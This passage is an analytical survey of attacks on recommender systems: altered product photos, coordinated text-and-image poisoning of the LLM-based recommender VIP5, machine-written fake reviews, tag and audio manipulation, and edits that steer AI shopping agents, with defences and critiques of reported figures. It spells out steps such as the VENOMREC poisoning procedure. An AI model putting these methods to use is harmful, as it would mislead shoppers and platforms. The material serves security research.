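The insider attack's figures are very large, but they are only an upper bound. On DVBPR, the expert attack raised the number of users with an average Amazon item in their top five from about 34 to about 2,200. Pasting in the jeans, which takes no technical knowledge, raised it to about 620. On Tradesy, pasting in the grey coat mostly failed, which Liu and Larson attribute to the coat itself rarely ranking high.

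A shortlist in random order would put the cold item in the top five for 0.5% of users. With their original photos, the cold items did worse than that because they were competing with items already selected for each user. The semantic attack beat 0.5% in only one of the eight rows, and the expert attack in four. Every shortlist was also guaranteed to include the cold item, to imitate a platform that deliberately mixes new items into people's lists so that those items can collect clicks. Without that guarantee, a shortlist based on interactions alone would leave the item out, and its photo would have no effect.

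A single altered item could also push out others. On Amazon, the insider attack on AlexRank reduced the share of users whose top five included the item they actually chose from 1.87% to 1.40%. The expert and semantic attacks barely changed this figure.

In these results, each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which can leave visible marks. Liu and Larson argue that large changes are realistic because no platform can check every photo by hand, and that smaller changes usually work too. Their test on 100 items supports the second claim mainly for the insider attack. With a limit of 4 levels on Amazon, the insider attack still reached 79% of users on AlexRank and 29% on VBPR, but only 0.5% on DVBPR. At the same limit, the expert attack reached 0.08% on VBPR, less than the original photos did, and 0.21% on DVBPR. Changes too small to see therefore achieved little for a seller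 with realistic knowledge. Recommenders with shorter embeddings were easier to attack, and platforms may shorten embeddings to save storage.

### Compression and adversarial training

JPEG compression and reducing the number of bits per colour both discard fine detail, and Liu and Larson tried each at several strengths. They counted a defence as successful if it returned the altered item's exposure to the average for unaltered cold items. Some setting achieved this against the expert attack on both VBPR and DVBPR in both shops, but against the insider attack only on DVBPR at Tradesy. A platform would have to treat every photo this way, and the strongest settings make products hard to recognise. Neither method can remove a pasted-in pair of jeans, because anything that removed the jeans would also remove the product. Platforms that resize and recompress uploads may already be weakening the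 pixel attacks somewhat.

AMR adds worst-case noise to the image features during training to teach the recommender to rank correctly despite it. It ranked the items users actually chose better than VBPR did. But it made the insider attack more effective, raising its reach from 27% to 75% on Amazon and from 8% to 29% on Tradesy, and it hardly changed the expert attack. In tests by Oh and colleagues, though, AMR resisted rewritten descriptions fairly well. AMR probably failed against the image attacks because its training noise has a fixed size in the feature space, and a change of 32 levels per pixel value can push the features much further than that. It may also rely more on photos than VBPR does.

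A platform could instead use an image network that already resists manipulated pictures. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* and concluded that it does not protect the recommender. Researchers have since tried stronger forms of adversarial training.

### Changing the category or changing the ranking

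The first attacks on visual recommenders aimed, like attacks on image classifiers, to make a network mislabel a picture. In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) took photos from a category that the system seldom recommends, such as socks, and altered them so that the image network labelled them as a more popular category, such as running shoes. They used FGSM, a standard method that takes one step along the signs of the gradients, and PGD, another that takes many small steps. On two fashion datasets, the altered photos changed the recommendation lists of VBPR and AMR, while people still judged the pictures as before.

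Altering a photo so that an image classifier assigns it to a popular category may not raise the item, because a recommender like VBPR uses the network's features and ignores its labels. The photo's label can change from "sock" to "running shoe" without its features changing in a way that raises the item's predicted scores for users. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method also offers little to somebody selling one shoe among thousands, because the item already belongs to the popular category and there is no label to change.

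Liu and Larson reran the category attack in their own setting, aiming at T-shirts on Amazon and suits on Tradesy. It raised top-five exposure in five of twelve combinations of method, recommender and shop, and lowered it slightly in the other seven. Its largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, with FGSM on VBPR at Tradesy, where the expert attack gained only 0.3. On Amazon, the expert attack gained 1.3 points on VBPR and 6.4 on DVBPR, while the category attack gained at most 0.7 on either. Liu and Larson call the category attack an insider attack because it uses the training data to find the most popular category, but a seller who can guess a best-selling product can presumably guess a best-selling category too.

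### Finding the direction from rankings alone

Cohen and colleagues tested how far an attacker can get by uploading photos and watching where the item lands. Their attacker has a copy of the public image network and can therefore calculate how each pixel affects each of its 2,048 features. How each feature affects the score is unknown. The two effects combine through the chain rule:

**effect of a pixel on the score = sum over features of (effect of the feature on the score × effect of the pixel on the feature)**

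To estimate how each of the photo's 2,048 features affects the item's score, the attacker makes several versions of the photo with tiny random differences. They run each version through the copy of the network to get its features, then upload it to get its score. Each version gives one linear equation relating the differences in features to the difference in score. If there are fewer versions than features, infinitely many solutions fit, and the attacker takes the one with the smallest overall length. They then move every pixel value one level in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.

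Shops normally rank items without showing scores, so Cohen and colleagues replace the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank and N is the size of the catalogue. In a catalogue of 455,412 items, rank 100,000 becomes 0.7804 and rank 99,000 becomes 0.7826. Even spacing is a fair approximation here because the versions of the image are so alike that their real scores lie in a narrow band. The scale of the scores doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

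Solving the equations exactly, with 2,048 random versions per step, failed because the solution fitted those particular versions too closely. Using 16 versions per step worked much better, reaching a success rate of about 50% after 15 steps, or 240 uploads. The researchers stopped all attacks at 20 steps because noise became visible on the white backgrounds of product photos beyond that point. At 20 steps, the altered photos scored 0.942 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical.

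The main test used 100 random user-item pairs. The figures below are the share of pairs in which the item entered the user's top 20 out of the whole catalogue, after 640 uploads in the black-box cases. They measure success against one chosen user, so they are not comparable with Liu and Larson's exposure figures. DeepStyle is a model related to VBPR that also uses product categories.

| Dataset and recommender | Full access to the model | Scores visible | Full ranking visible | Top 1% of ranking visible |
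|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VBPR | 91% | 58% | 53% | 23% |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 83% | 52% | 54% | 10% |
| Electronics, VBPR | 60% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Electronics, DeepStyle | 66% | 29% | 29% | 20% |

Attackers who saw only the ranking did almost as well as those who saw the scores. The 50% for electronics is odd because attackers who saw less did better. With only 100 pairs, it may be partly chance, or a side effect of the extra accounts this version uses. The attack worked on electronics even though photos improved VBPR's AUC there by only 2%, compared with 23% for clothing. A platform might add photos for a small gain in quality and take on a much larger risk.

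How much the attacker knew about the users made a large difference. To target one person, the attacker needs that person's purchase history, copies it into a new account and optimises the photo for that account. To target a segment, the attacker creates an account with a single purchase, such as a particular shoe, and hopes to reach everybody who bought it. To target the general public, the attacker creates 200 accounts with one random purchase each. Optimising for these accounts in turn failed, because a change that raised the item's score for one account lowered it for many others. It worked better to sort the accounts by the item's current score and always optimise for the one a quarter of the way down, giving up on the least interested users.

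The attack worked best on individuals, less well on segments and least well on the general public. With only the top 1% of each ranking visible, the attack on the general public reached about 1.6% of users. This is still a lot, since an average item in the catalogue appears in the top 20 for 0.004% of users. But the attacker has to change one product's photo hundreds of times and see the effect each time, and a platform could easily limit how often sellers change photos. Chen and colleagues add that a seller rarely knows a shopper's whole history.

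Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing an item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category. This raised items by thousands of places on average but almost never into a top 20. The expert attack, which also imitates a popular photo, appeared much more effective in Liu and Larson's tests, probably in part because each item competed with only 1,001 others instead of several hundred thousand.

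### Making the altered photo look natural

Chen and colleagues designed IPDGI to fix two weaknesses of the expert attack, which visibly distorts images and depends on a lucky choice of hook. IPDGI first groups the catalogue's photos by similarity and uses the most popular item in the target's group as the reference. A shoe then imitates a popular shoe instead of a pair of jeans, so a smaller change is enough.

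IPDGI passes the pixel change through a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce images by removing noise step by step. The attacker mixes the change into the noise, and the model then removes the noise. Because the model was trained on ordinary photos, this step makes the result look more like one, while a further constraint keeps it close to the original. On Amazon beauty and baby products, IPDGI gave unpopular items more exposure than the earlier ranking attacks on VBPR, DVBPR and AMR, with better image quality and hardly any loss in recommendation quality. The attacker still has to know which image network the platform uses.

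A photo made to fool one recommender may not fool another. To address this, another 2024 attack, by Yang and colleagues, transfers the visual style of popular items onto the target's photo. *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack SPAF and compares it with the paper's own attack, which assumes no knowledge of the recommender or its image network.

AUV-Fusion uses the real purchase histories of 10% of the shop's users to learn what shoppers like, and creates no fake users. A graph network combines these histories with the photos' features to produce user embeddings. A second network turns the embeddings into a change to the compressed version of the item's photo inside a diffusion model, which then redraws the photo in 50 steps. Training rewards new photos that keep the original's meaning and structure and whose features, taken from a standard public network, match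 the user embeddings.

The targets were the ten items with the fewest interactions. These are the shares of users with a target in their top five on Amazon menswear:

| Recommender | Expert | Insider | SPAF | AUV-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.021% | 0.117% | 0.241% | 2.047% |
| DVBPR | 0.024% | 0.028% | 0.061% | 0.109% |
| AMR | 0.179% | 0.372% | 0.488% | 0.946% |

The insider attack reached 72% of users on DVBPR when Liu and Larson gave it the platform's own embeddings. Without them, it reached 0.028%, or about ten users. AUV-Fusion did best in every row of the results table, but on DVBPR it reached only about 37 of 34,244 users. On Tradesy, it was about level with SPAF against VBPR and ahead against the other two recommenders.

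The purchase histories probably do not explain AUV-Fusion's lead. When Ling and colleagues removed the change derived from user embeddings, so that the diffusion model only redrew the photo, exposure on VBPR was still 0.818%, over three times SPAF's figure. An attack prepared with data from Tradesy and used on Amazon reached 1.881%, almost as much as one prepared with Amazon's own data. Either redrawing a photo helps by itself, perhaps by making it more like a typical product picture, or these photos already had high exposure before they were altered. The comparison has no figure for the unaltered photos, which would settle the question.

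The researchers also showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of photos, one original and one altered, for five seconds each, and asked them to pick the original. People who cannot tell the difference would be right half the time, and the results for AUV-Fusion were closer to this than those for the other attacks. This is better evidence that the images look natural than a limit on pixel changes or a similarity score. The test is stricter than real life in one respect, because shoppers never see the original next to the altered version.

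*SC-DAG* (2025), another diffusion attack, also aims for less visible changes. It argues that existing methods choose reference images that don't match the target's meaning and spread their changes across the picture without enough control.

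## What happens when text and images are altered together?

The attacks described so far mostly change either the title or the photo. Many recommenders use both, which could help either the attacker or the defender. If a seller gives a sock a title that imitates running shoes, the unchanged photo might limit how far the item moves. But the seller can also change the photo, and a matching title and photo might move the item further than either could alone.

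### Does an untouched photo correct a false title?

In the simplest recommenders it can't. When a system joins the text and image embeddings end to end, the content part of the score is a sum:

**content score = (user text vector · text embedding) + (user image vector · image embedding)**

If a recommender scores an item by adding a text term and an image term, a new title that raises the text term by 0.40 raises the score by 0.40, whatever the photo shows. Averaging the two terms would halve that gain to 0.20, but it would also halve the gain from an honest improvement. To correct for a false title, the model has to compare the title with the photo and rely less on the title when they disagree.

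In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks that combine three inputs, such as video frames, motion and sound, by altering one input at a time. Altering any single input could make a network fail even though the other two were clean. The researchers then added a small network trained to spot the input that disagrees with the others, and a fusion step that leaves that input out. Under attack, this beat earlier robust methods by 7.8% to 25.2% on recognising actions, but by only 1.6% to 6.7% on judging sentiment, the one task that included text. A shop usually has only a text and a photo for each item, so a disagreement doesn't show which of them the seller altered.

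In many recommenders, photos have little influence. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, replaced the text or image features of 14 recommenders with noise or constants, both in training and in ranking. For FREEDOM, a recommender that links items with similar content, replacing the text cut NDCG@10 on baby products by 28.0%, and replacing both text and images cut it by 29.5%. Replacing the images made little difference to most of the 14, so an accurate photo is unlikely to make up for a misleading title in these models. However, the datasets left out items with fewer than five interactions, and photos may matter more for new items, as He and McAuley found.

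Changing both image and text also takes some coordination. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) were early to attack the two jointly in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, though not in recommenders. For recommender systems, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) found in *Band Together* that image and text changes planned separately favour different groups of users and so weaken each other.

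### VENOMREC: coordinated edits in the training data

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between text and image protects a recommender against an attacker who changes only one of them, but helps an attacker who changes both. Their main target is *VIP5* (2023), a recommender built on a language model. Its input is a written prompt with the user's history, in which each item appears as its text plus a few tokens computed from its photo. The language model's attention layers combine the two using weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects each other part, which links particular words to particular patches of the photo.

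The attack is a poisoning attack. The attacker controls a small share of user accounts, including their purchase histories and the reviews and photos they post, and the platform later fine-tunes its model on this material. The attacker cannot see the platform's model but knows which public encoders it builds on, and uses them as a surrogate. The steps are:

1. Pick items in the target's category that already get a lot of exposure, for example from a public best-seller list. Embed the text and photo of each, average the embeddings and rescale the average to length one. This is the point to move the target towards.
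2. Use the surrogate's attention weights to find the words and image patches that matter most when it combines text and photo.
3. Change the features of those patches slightly. The attacker tries several small changes and keeps the one that brings the item's combined embedding closest to the average.
4. Replace some of the chosen words with whichever candidates bring the embedding closer still. Reject replacements that read badly or no longer match the photo.
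5. Recalculate the attention weights, since the edits have changed them, and repeat from step 2 until the embedding is close enough or the allowed rounds run out.
6. Put the altered item into the histories of the controlled accounts and wait for the platform to fine-tune.

The tests used Amazon data on clothing, sports and toy products, and MicroLens, a short-video dataset. The attacker controlled 0.1% of users, about 39 accounts for clothing, and promoted one item from the 20% with the fewest interactions. On the Amazon data, the attack raised the item's average exposure in the top 20 from zero to 0.73, which was 0.52 above the best competing attack in each test. The average covers prompts from training and "zero-shot" prompts, *VIP5*'s term for wording that did not appear in training.

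These figures probably overstate the effect in a real shop. Without an attack, the system put the item a clothing shopper chose in the top 20 for 34% of users, which is implausibly good for a catalogue of 23,033 products. The test probably ranked a short list of candidates, as a later study by the same lead researchers did with 99. On a list of about 100, a randomly placed item would reach the top 20 for about 20% of users. VENOMREC would still do much better than that, but an item that reaches the top 20 among 100 candidates may rank far lower in a full catalogue.

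Guan and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time. These are the exposure figures for clothing with the familiar prompts:

| What the attacker does | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Fake histories, item unchanged | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Also alters the photo | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Also alters the text, independently | 7.2% | 56.2% |
| Coordinates the two edits | 11.6% | 71.7% |

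Coordinating the edits added about 15 points in the top 20, which is some evidence that consistent edits help more than separate ones. But altering the photo without changing the text also added 15 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean text corrects a manipulated photo. The fake histories alone reached twice the 13.3% exposure of the best competing attack.

A second measurement also fits the explanation poorly. If the edits work by pushing text and image in the same direction, the two shifts should have a cosine similarity close to 1, but the values were 0.046 for clothing, 0.084 for sports and 0.0003 for toys. The attack did best on toys, where the similarity was lowest, with 87% exposure. The edits may still be coordinated in some other way, since the attack optimises the combined embedding and not the two shifts.

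With a larger language model inside VIP5, the attack reached 48.5% on clothing and 55.8% on sports, again well ahead of the others. On toys it reached 96.5%, but simply inserting the target at random places in the fake histories reached 95.4%. The attack also worked on DiffMM, a recommender without a language model, reaching between 63% and 90% on the Amazon data. On clothing, top-5 exposure rose from about 3% when the attacker controlled 0.05% of users to 85% when they controlled 0.7%. Spreading the same accounts over several targets reduced top-20 exposure from 72% for one target to 29% for three and 13% for five.

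The cost to ordinary users was modest but not zero. NDCG@10 fell by 3% on clothing and 6% on toys.

### Three defences that did not look at the photo

Guan and colleagues tested three defences on the clothing data. One removes users whose histories are statistically unusual, for example in length or in the popularity of the items. Another normalises text by lowercasing it, stripping punctuation, removing duplicate words and limiting its length. A third deletes words that are rare or absent in clean reviews and listings.

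| Defence | Top-20 exposure, familiar prompts | Top-20 exposure, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 73.2% |
| Removing unusual users | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| Normalising text | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Deleting rare words | 68.2% | 63.6% |

Exposure never fell below 63.57%. The rare-word filter did better in the top 5 with new prompts, cutting exposure from 13.4% to 7.5%. Text normalisation, however, raised top-5 exposure with familiar prompts from 11.6% to 14.8%.

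This is a weak test of what a platform could do. None of the defences checks photos or compares them with the text. The filter on users had to find about 39 accounts, whose histories the attacker had filled with popular items. Cleaning one channel left most of the effect in place, which is unsurprising because the fake histories and the photo each contribute so much.

### C3H: one seller, one listing

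*C3H* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the same lead researchers, assumes a much weaker attacker, a seller who can edit only the text and photo of one item. The seller never queries the recommender, which is already trained. C3H is therefore an evasion attack, whereas VENOMREC requires the platform to retrain.

Recommenders like VIP5 compress each photo into a few tokens before comparing items, which loses many details. A product feature should count for more if it survives this compression and appears in both the text and the photo. The seller can guess which features these are because the encoders are public. Guan and colleagues describe altering a listing to show these features as hijacking the model's decision criteria, because the listing exploits how the model already ranks items instead of confusing it.

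C3H takes phrases from the listing that also match the photo and gives each phrase two scores:

**survival = 1 − (1 − prominence in text) × (1 − prominence in image)**

**agreement = weight of position in text × similarity to photo**

C3H chooses the phrases that guide its edits to the text and image by scoring each phrase on prominence and agreement. The prominence score is high if the phrase is prominent in either the text or the image. For example, a phrase with a prominence of 0.5 in the text and 0.4 in the image scores 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.70. The agreement score depends on both, because it multiplies the phrase's weight in the text by its similarity to the photo. The weight is 1.0 in the title and 0.5 in the body, so a phrase with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.30 in the title and 0.15 in the body. C3H ranks the phrases on each score, converts the ranks to numbers between 0 and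 1, and multiplies each phrase's two numbers. It uses the two phrases with the highest products.

C3H edits the text only by deleting and reordering the seller's own words. It removes filler and negative words and puts the chosen phrases first. It leaves the photo alone, crops it in one of three ways, or slightly changes its brightness and contrast. Finally, it compares the new listing with the old one and restores the original if they differ too much. The whole process takes about 34 seconds per item on one graphics card.

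The targets were 9 items from MicroLens, 14 beauty products and 6 sports products, all with zero exposure in the clean system's top 20. For each target, exposure was measured on 1,000 users' lists of 99 candidates. The table shows the share of users with the target in their top 20.

| Data and prompt | Best of 15 other attacks | C3H, text only | C3H, photo only | C3H, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
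| MicroLens, few-shot | 19.7% | 18.2% | 16.2% | 27.3% |
| MicroLens, zero-shot | 19.0% | 18.1% | 16.7% | 27.4% |
| Beauty, few-shot | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Beauty, zero-shot | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Sports, few-shot | 2.1% | – | – | 2.8% |
| Sports, zero-shot | 9.6% | – | – | 10.6% |

C3H came first in every row, but its gain looks larger than it is because the targets started with zero exposure and could only go up. On MicroLens, all 15 other attacks, including ones that just insert typos, raised the targets' exposure to between 15% and 20%. The fair comparison is with these attacks, which C3H beat by about 8 points on MicroLens and 1 to 3 points elsewhere. Random placement among 99 candidates would give about 20%, so the beauty and sports products still did worse than an average item after the attack. The tests did not cover products that already rank reasonably well, which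 are the ones most sellers would want to push a little higher.

Small differences in this table may also be noise, because Guan and colleagues give no error bars and use very few targets. Editing one item can push the item a user chose out of the top 20 but can hardly bring it in. Yet on MicroLens with few-shot prompts, the share of users whose chosen item was in the top 20 rose from 43.2% before any attack to 43.7% under C3H and 45.0% under one of the other attacks. Something besides the target must have varied between runs, perhaps the other candidates.

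Editing both text and images had a larger effect than editing either one alone in every test. On MicroLens, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. The combined effect exceeded the sum only for beauty products with zero-shot prompts, at 6.2% against 5.1%.

The listings transferred partly to another model. Guan and colleagues tested them unchanged on Qwen2-VL-2B, a general vision-language model with different encoders. With zero-shot prompts, C3H reached between 10% and 19%, and no other attack exceeded 5%. With few-shot prompts containing two worked examples, C3H did best on the sports dataset but worse than several image attacks on the other two.

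Three filters for unusual content changed C3H's top-20 exposure on MicroLens by less than 0.4 points. This is expected, because a cropped photo and a tidied title look like those in any other listing.

An independent test also found that changing the photo adds little once the text is optimised. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), AI agents chose one of eight films or products, and a seller could edit only their own listing. Adding image changes to the edited text raised the chance of selection by 0 to 8 percentage points across four models and two tasks. Each figure comes from 100 rounds, so gains of a few points could be chance. Changes to both were also easier to detect. A model told that one of the eight listings was manipulated identified it 18.5% of the time when only the text had changed and 26% when both had,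 against 12.5% for guessing.

### What an ordinary seller could copy

A seller can read a best-seller list, download the encoders VENOMREC uses and rewrite an item's text, but the rest of the attack is harder. It needs accounts with plausible purchase histories, and 0.1% of users is 39 accounts in the clothing data but would be 10,000 on a platform with ten million users. The attack also edits the features that the encoder computes from image patches, and a seller cannot upload those features directly. The seller would have to find a real photo that produces the same features, which the experiments do not attempt.

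A seller could do everything C3H does, and many sellers already reorder titles and crop photos because marketplaces encourage it. But a seller can't control whether the item gets onto the shortlist, which these experiments guaranteed, as Liu and Larson's did. A real seller can also check where the item ranks and try again, which C3H rules out, so a patient seller might get better results than these figures show.

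A platform would find it difficult to forbid such edits, because each one is ordinary and adds no false claim. Deletions are the exception, since removing negative words can hide a drawback that the original listing disclosed. A check that the new text resembles the old may well fail to catch this.

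## Can tags, reviews, audio and user attributes be manipulated too?

Attackers can manipulate tags, reviews, audio and user attributes, but how much they gain varies widely between experiments. Much of this material, unlike titles and photos, comes from people other than the seller.

### Tags

Any user of MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose data many researchers use, can tag a film. *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) tests what an attacker could achieve by changing those tags. As in the earlier study of slightly edited film descriptions, the recommender retrieves films that match a user's profile, and a language model picks the final list. The profile here is the average of the embeddings of the films the user has rated.

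The data covered 365 users and 3,079 films, and about 70% of films had no tags. The attacker could see recommendations but not the model, and changed one, three or five tags per film while leaving titles and genres alone. The aim was to show unpopular films more and popular films less. For each film, the attacker gives every candidate tag a score and picks the highest:

**tag score = log(tag's frequency in the opposite popularity class ÷ its frequency in the film's own class) × similarity of tag and film**

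Suppose a tag makes up 2% of the tags on popular films and 0.5% of those on unpopular ones. If its similarity to an unpopular film is 0.5, it scores log 4 × 0.5 = 0.69 for that film. A tag that is twenty times as common on popular films but has a similarity of 0.1 scores only 0.30, so the tag that suits the film better ranks higher.

One version of the attack draws candidates for each film from similar films in other popularity classes. The other uses the same pool for the whole catalogue. The table gives retrieval results as ranges across the three tag counts. Popularity lift measures how popular the recommended films are, and hit rates measure how often the system found a film the user had chosen.

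| Measure | No attack | Tags chosen per film | Uniform tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity lift | 0.94 | 0.92–0.93 | 1.39–1.62 |
| Hit rate, popular films | 32.3% | 28.1–30.2% | 40.1–43.8% |
| Hit rate, unpopular films | 9.1% | 4.5% | 3.0–6.1% |
| Coverage of unpopular films | 0.73% | 0.45–0.46% | 0.12–0.15% |

Tags chosen for each film pushed popular films down slightly, but neither version promoted unpopular films, whose coverage fell in every case. The hit rate for unpopular films fell from 9.1% to 4.5%, which could easily be chance. Their hit rates are all multiples of 1/66, so this was probably a fall from six cases to three.

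Uniform tags backfired by making popular films more prominent. One likely reason is that users' profiles are averages of films they have rated, and most of those are popular. If the popular films all receive tags from one pool, the profiles move in the same direction as the films.

Nazary and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write a description of every film and extracted new tags from it, which they call a partial defence. Their results for popular films suggest otherwise. With the generated text, attacking with tags chosen for each film cut the popularity lift from 1.36 to about 0.94, a much larger change than without it. The attack may have only undone the effect of the generated text, since the lift was 0.94 before that text was added. Uniform tags also lowered the lift with the generated text, to between 0.95 and 1.20, although the paper states that they raised it.

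An attacker would need to change tags across the catalogue to copy this experiment. A seller in a shop cannot edit a rival's tags, and on an open tagging site that many changes would be easy to notice. The results give little reason to think that a seller can promote an obscure item through its tags alone.

### Reviews

Some recommenders use reviews as input. DeepCoNN, for example, encodes all of a user's reviews as one vector and all of an item's reviews as another. A review from an outsider with an account can therefore change an item's content embedding, as an edited description would.

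*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGAN, an attack that attaches machine-written reviews to fake accounts. Each account imitates a real user's ratings and gives the target product the highest rating. A language model writes a review for every rating, guided by the product's photo, its description and real reviews of similar-looking products. The attacker then improves the accounts against a surrogate recommender that uses reviews and a detector that looks for fakes.

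These are the shares of users whose top ten recommendations included the target item, measured on Amazon musical instruments data with fake accounts equal to 3% of real ones. R-Trojan is an older attack that generates simpler reviews.

| Recommender | Reads reviews | Best ratings-only attack | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | No | 48.0% | 55.3% | 63.1% |
| NCF | No | 27.1% | 33.8% | 42.1% |
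| LightGCN | No | 15.1% | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| DeepCoNN | Yes | – | 39.9% | 56.2% |

Yang and colleagues credit the reviews for RAGAN's lead, but the first three recommenders don't use reviews, so the text can only have helped there by changing which ratings the attacker chose. DeepCoNN does use the text, but the comparison has no ratings-only attack. Without the real reviews as examples, RAGAN's exposure on DeepCoNN fell to 40.6%, which suggests that review quality matters. The same change cut exposure on WRMF to 55.8%, so part of the fall on DeepCoNN probably came from the ratings.

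Against DeepCoNN, the attack used just seven or so fake accounts, equal to 0.5% of users in this dataset, to put the target product in a third of users' top-ten recommendations. But the catalogue has only 900 products, so the target had little competition.

The experiment in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the text from the ratings better. Each fake account is a language-model agent with an invented personality that would plausibly like the target product. When the agent reviews other products, it mentions features they share with the target. If the target is a gaming monitor, for example, the agent might call a game controller an immersive peripheral. The recommender then treats real people who buy the controller as people who want what the monitor offers.

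The researchers promoted ten random items in Amazon books data, using fake accounts equal in number to 5% of the 3,441 users. They tested two recommenders that combine review text with ID vectors, one early in the calculation and the other late. The table shows average exposure in the top ten.

| What the fake accounts post | Early combination | Late combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with random numbers in place of review text | 0.72% | 0.58% |
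| Ratings and ordinary reviews | 0.78% | 0.56% |
| Ratings and reviews that mention the target's features | 1.12% | 0.63% |

Ordinary reviews added almost nothing, much like the praise words that failed in product titles. Reviews that mentioned the target's features raised exposure on the early-combination system from about 25 users to 39, a small gain for 172 fake accounts. On the late-combination system, they reached about two more users than ratings alone.

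The same attack reached 18.9% of users on a recommender that learns from ratings alone, so using reviews seems to have protected the other two. The DeepCoNN results don't show the same protection. The studies used different recommenders and targets, and it is hard to say which result is more typical.

### Audio

A musician who uploads a song supplies all the data that an audio-based recommender has about it. FM4 Soundpark, the music site of the Austrian radio station FM4, let little-known artists upload songs and suggested five similar songs for each one. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022) studied this recommender on 5,000 songs from the site.

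The system takes the middle two minutes of a song and describes the sound of each short slice with 20 numbers. It summarises the slices as a bell-shaped probability distribution and recommends the five songs with the nearest distributions. The similarity score has no ID term, so listeners' behaviour cannot correct it.

The attack exploits hubness, the tendency of a few items in high-dimensional data to be near everything else. Suppose songs are scattered at random around a centre, most of them at a distance of 10 from it. With very many dimensions, any two songs lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre, so by Pythagoras they are about √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 apart. A song at a distance of 9 from the centre is only about √(9² + 10²) = 13.5 from each of the others. It is closer to most songs than they are to each other, so it appears on a great many lists. In two dimensions, the same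 song would be near only the songs on its own side of the centre.

Songs at Soundpark appeared on five recommendation lists on average, but one appeared on 393, and 1,663 songs (33%) appeared on none. Hoedt and colleagues call a song a hub if it is on at least 25 lists, and 202 songs were hubs.

The attacker picks the hub closest to their own song and adds quiet noise that moves the song's distribution towards the hub's. They build the noise in many small steps that follow the signs of the gradients, as in the attacks on photos. This requires full knowledge of how the system describes and compares songs. The attack turned 2,206 songs, or 44.1%, into hubs. On average, the music was about 8,000 times as powerful as the noise, a difference of 39 decibels. Listeners hardly notice the noise when the difference is above 40 decibels.

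The defence, Mutual Proximity, replaces the distance between two songs with a measure of whether each is near the other by its own standards:

**mutual proximity of x and y = share of songs that are farther from x than y is, and also farther from y than x is**

Suppose a hub is the nearest neighbour of some song, but 2,000 other songs are closer to the hub than that song is. The mutual proximity of the hub and the song is then at most about 0.6. Two songs that are each other's tenth-nearest neighbour score above 0.99, so the hub drops off the song's list. This defence left 3 hubs, cut the number of songs on no list to 408, and raised retrieval accuracy from 43.7% to 47.7%.

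Hoedt and colleagues then attacked the defended system with attackers who knew about the defence:

| Attack | Songs turned into hubs | Music relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no defence | 44.1% | 39.0 dB |
| Imitates a hub until the song passes the defence | 2.5% | 28.3 dB |
| Optimises an approximation of mutual proximity | 0.4% | 42.9 dB |
| The same, with no penalty for loud noise | 5.7% | 20.4 dB |

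The defence held up well in these tests. The most successful informed attacker had to add noise that a listener could hear when comparing the song with the original, and the songs that got through appeared on about 26 lists on average, compared with 42 before the defence. But the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the song appeared on fewer than 25 lists, so the figures don't show whether a musician could still go from five lists to 15, which might be worth the effort.

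The basic method compares every pair of songs, which is slow for a large catalogue, but faster approximations exist. Hoedt and colleagues expect the defence to help other recommenders that suffer from hubness, including ones based on interactions, but they tested it only on this one.

### User attributes

Some recommenders use a person's age, gender or occupation, which platforms often cannot check. A fake account that has only ratings gives such a system incomplete data and may stand out. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) therefore copy the attributes of real users and train a network to generate ratings that fit them.

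One attack added 50 fake accounts, each with at most 36 ratings, to a MovieLens dataset with 943 users. Before the attack, none of the five target films appeared in users' top five recommendations. In the best case, one film reached 57% of users, or 61% with a faster training method. An older generator given the same kind of attributes reached 30% for that film, so the improvement came from better ratings, not the attributes.

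One detector that looks for unusual accounts scored between 0.26 and 0.30, where 0.5 is guessing, so it rated the fake accounts as more normal than the real ones. The other detector found less than a fifth of the fake accounts.

The attack worked only when the attacker's surrogate treated attributes much as the real system did. When Wang and Du tried it on two versions of another recommender, the target reached 13.4% of users in the version that merges ratings and attributes into a single user vector, but only 0.5% in the version where attributes also feed directly into the score. They explain that feeding attributes in directly makes the score depend less on ratings, which the attacker had poisoned. The same accounts, with their attributes removed, also failed against systems that use only ratings.

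Most training rounds on the second recommender had little or no effect, so an attacker who cannot check the results would often fail. The false attributes seem to serve mainly as a disguise, and the experiments don't test whether they can promote an item by themselves.

### Knowledge graphs

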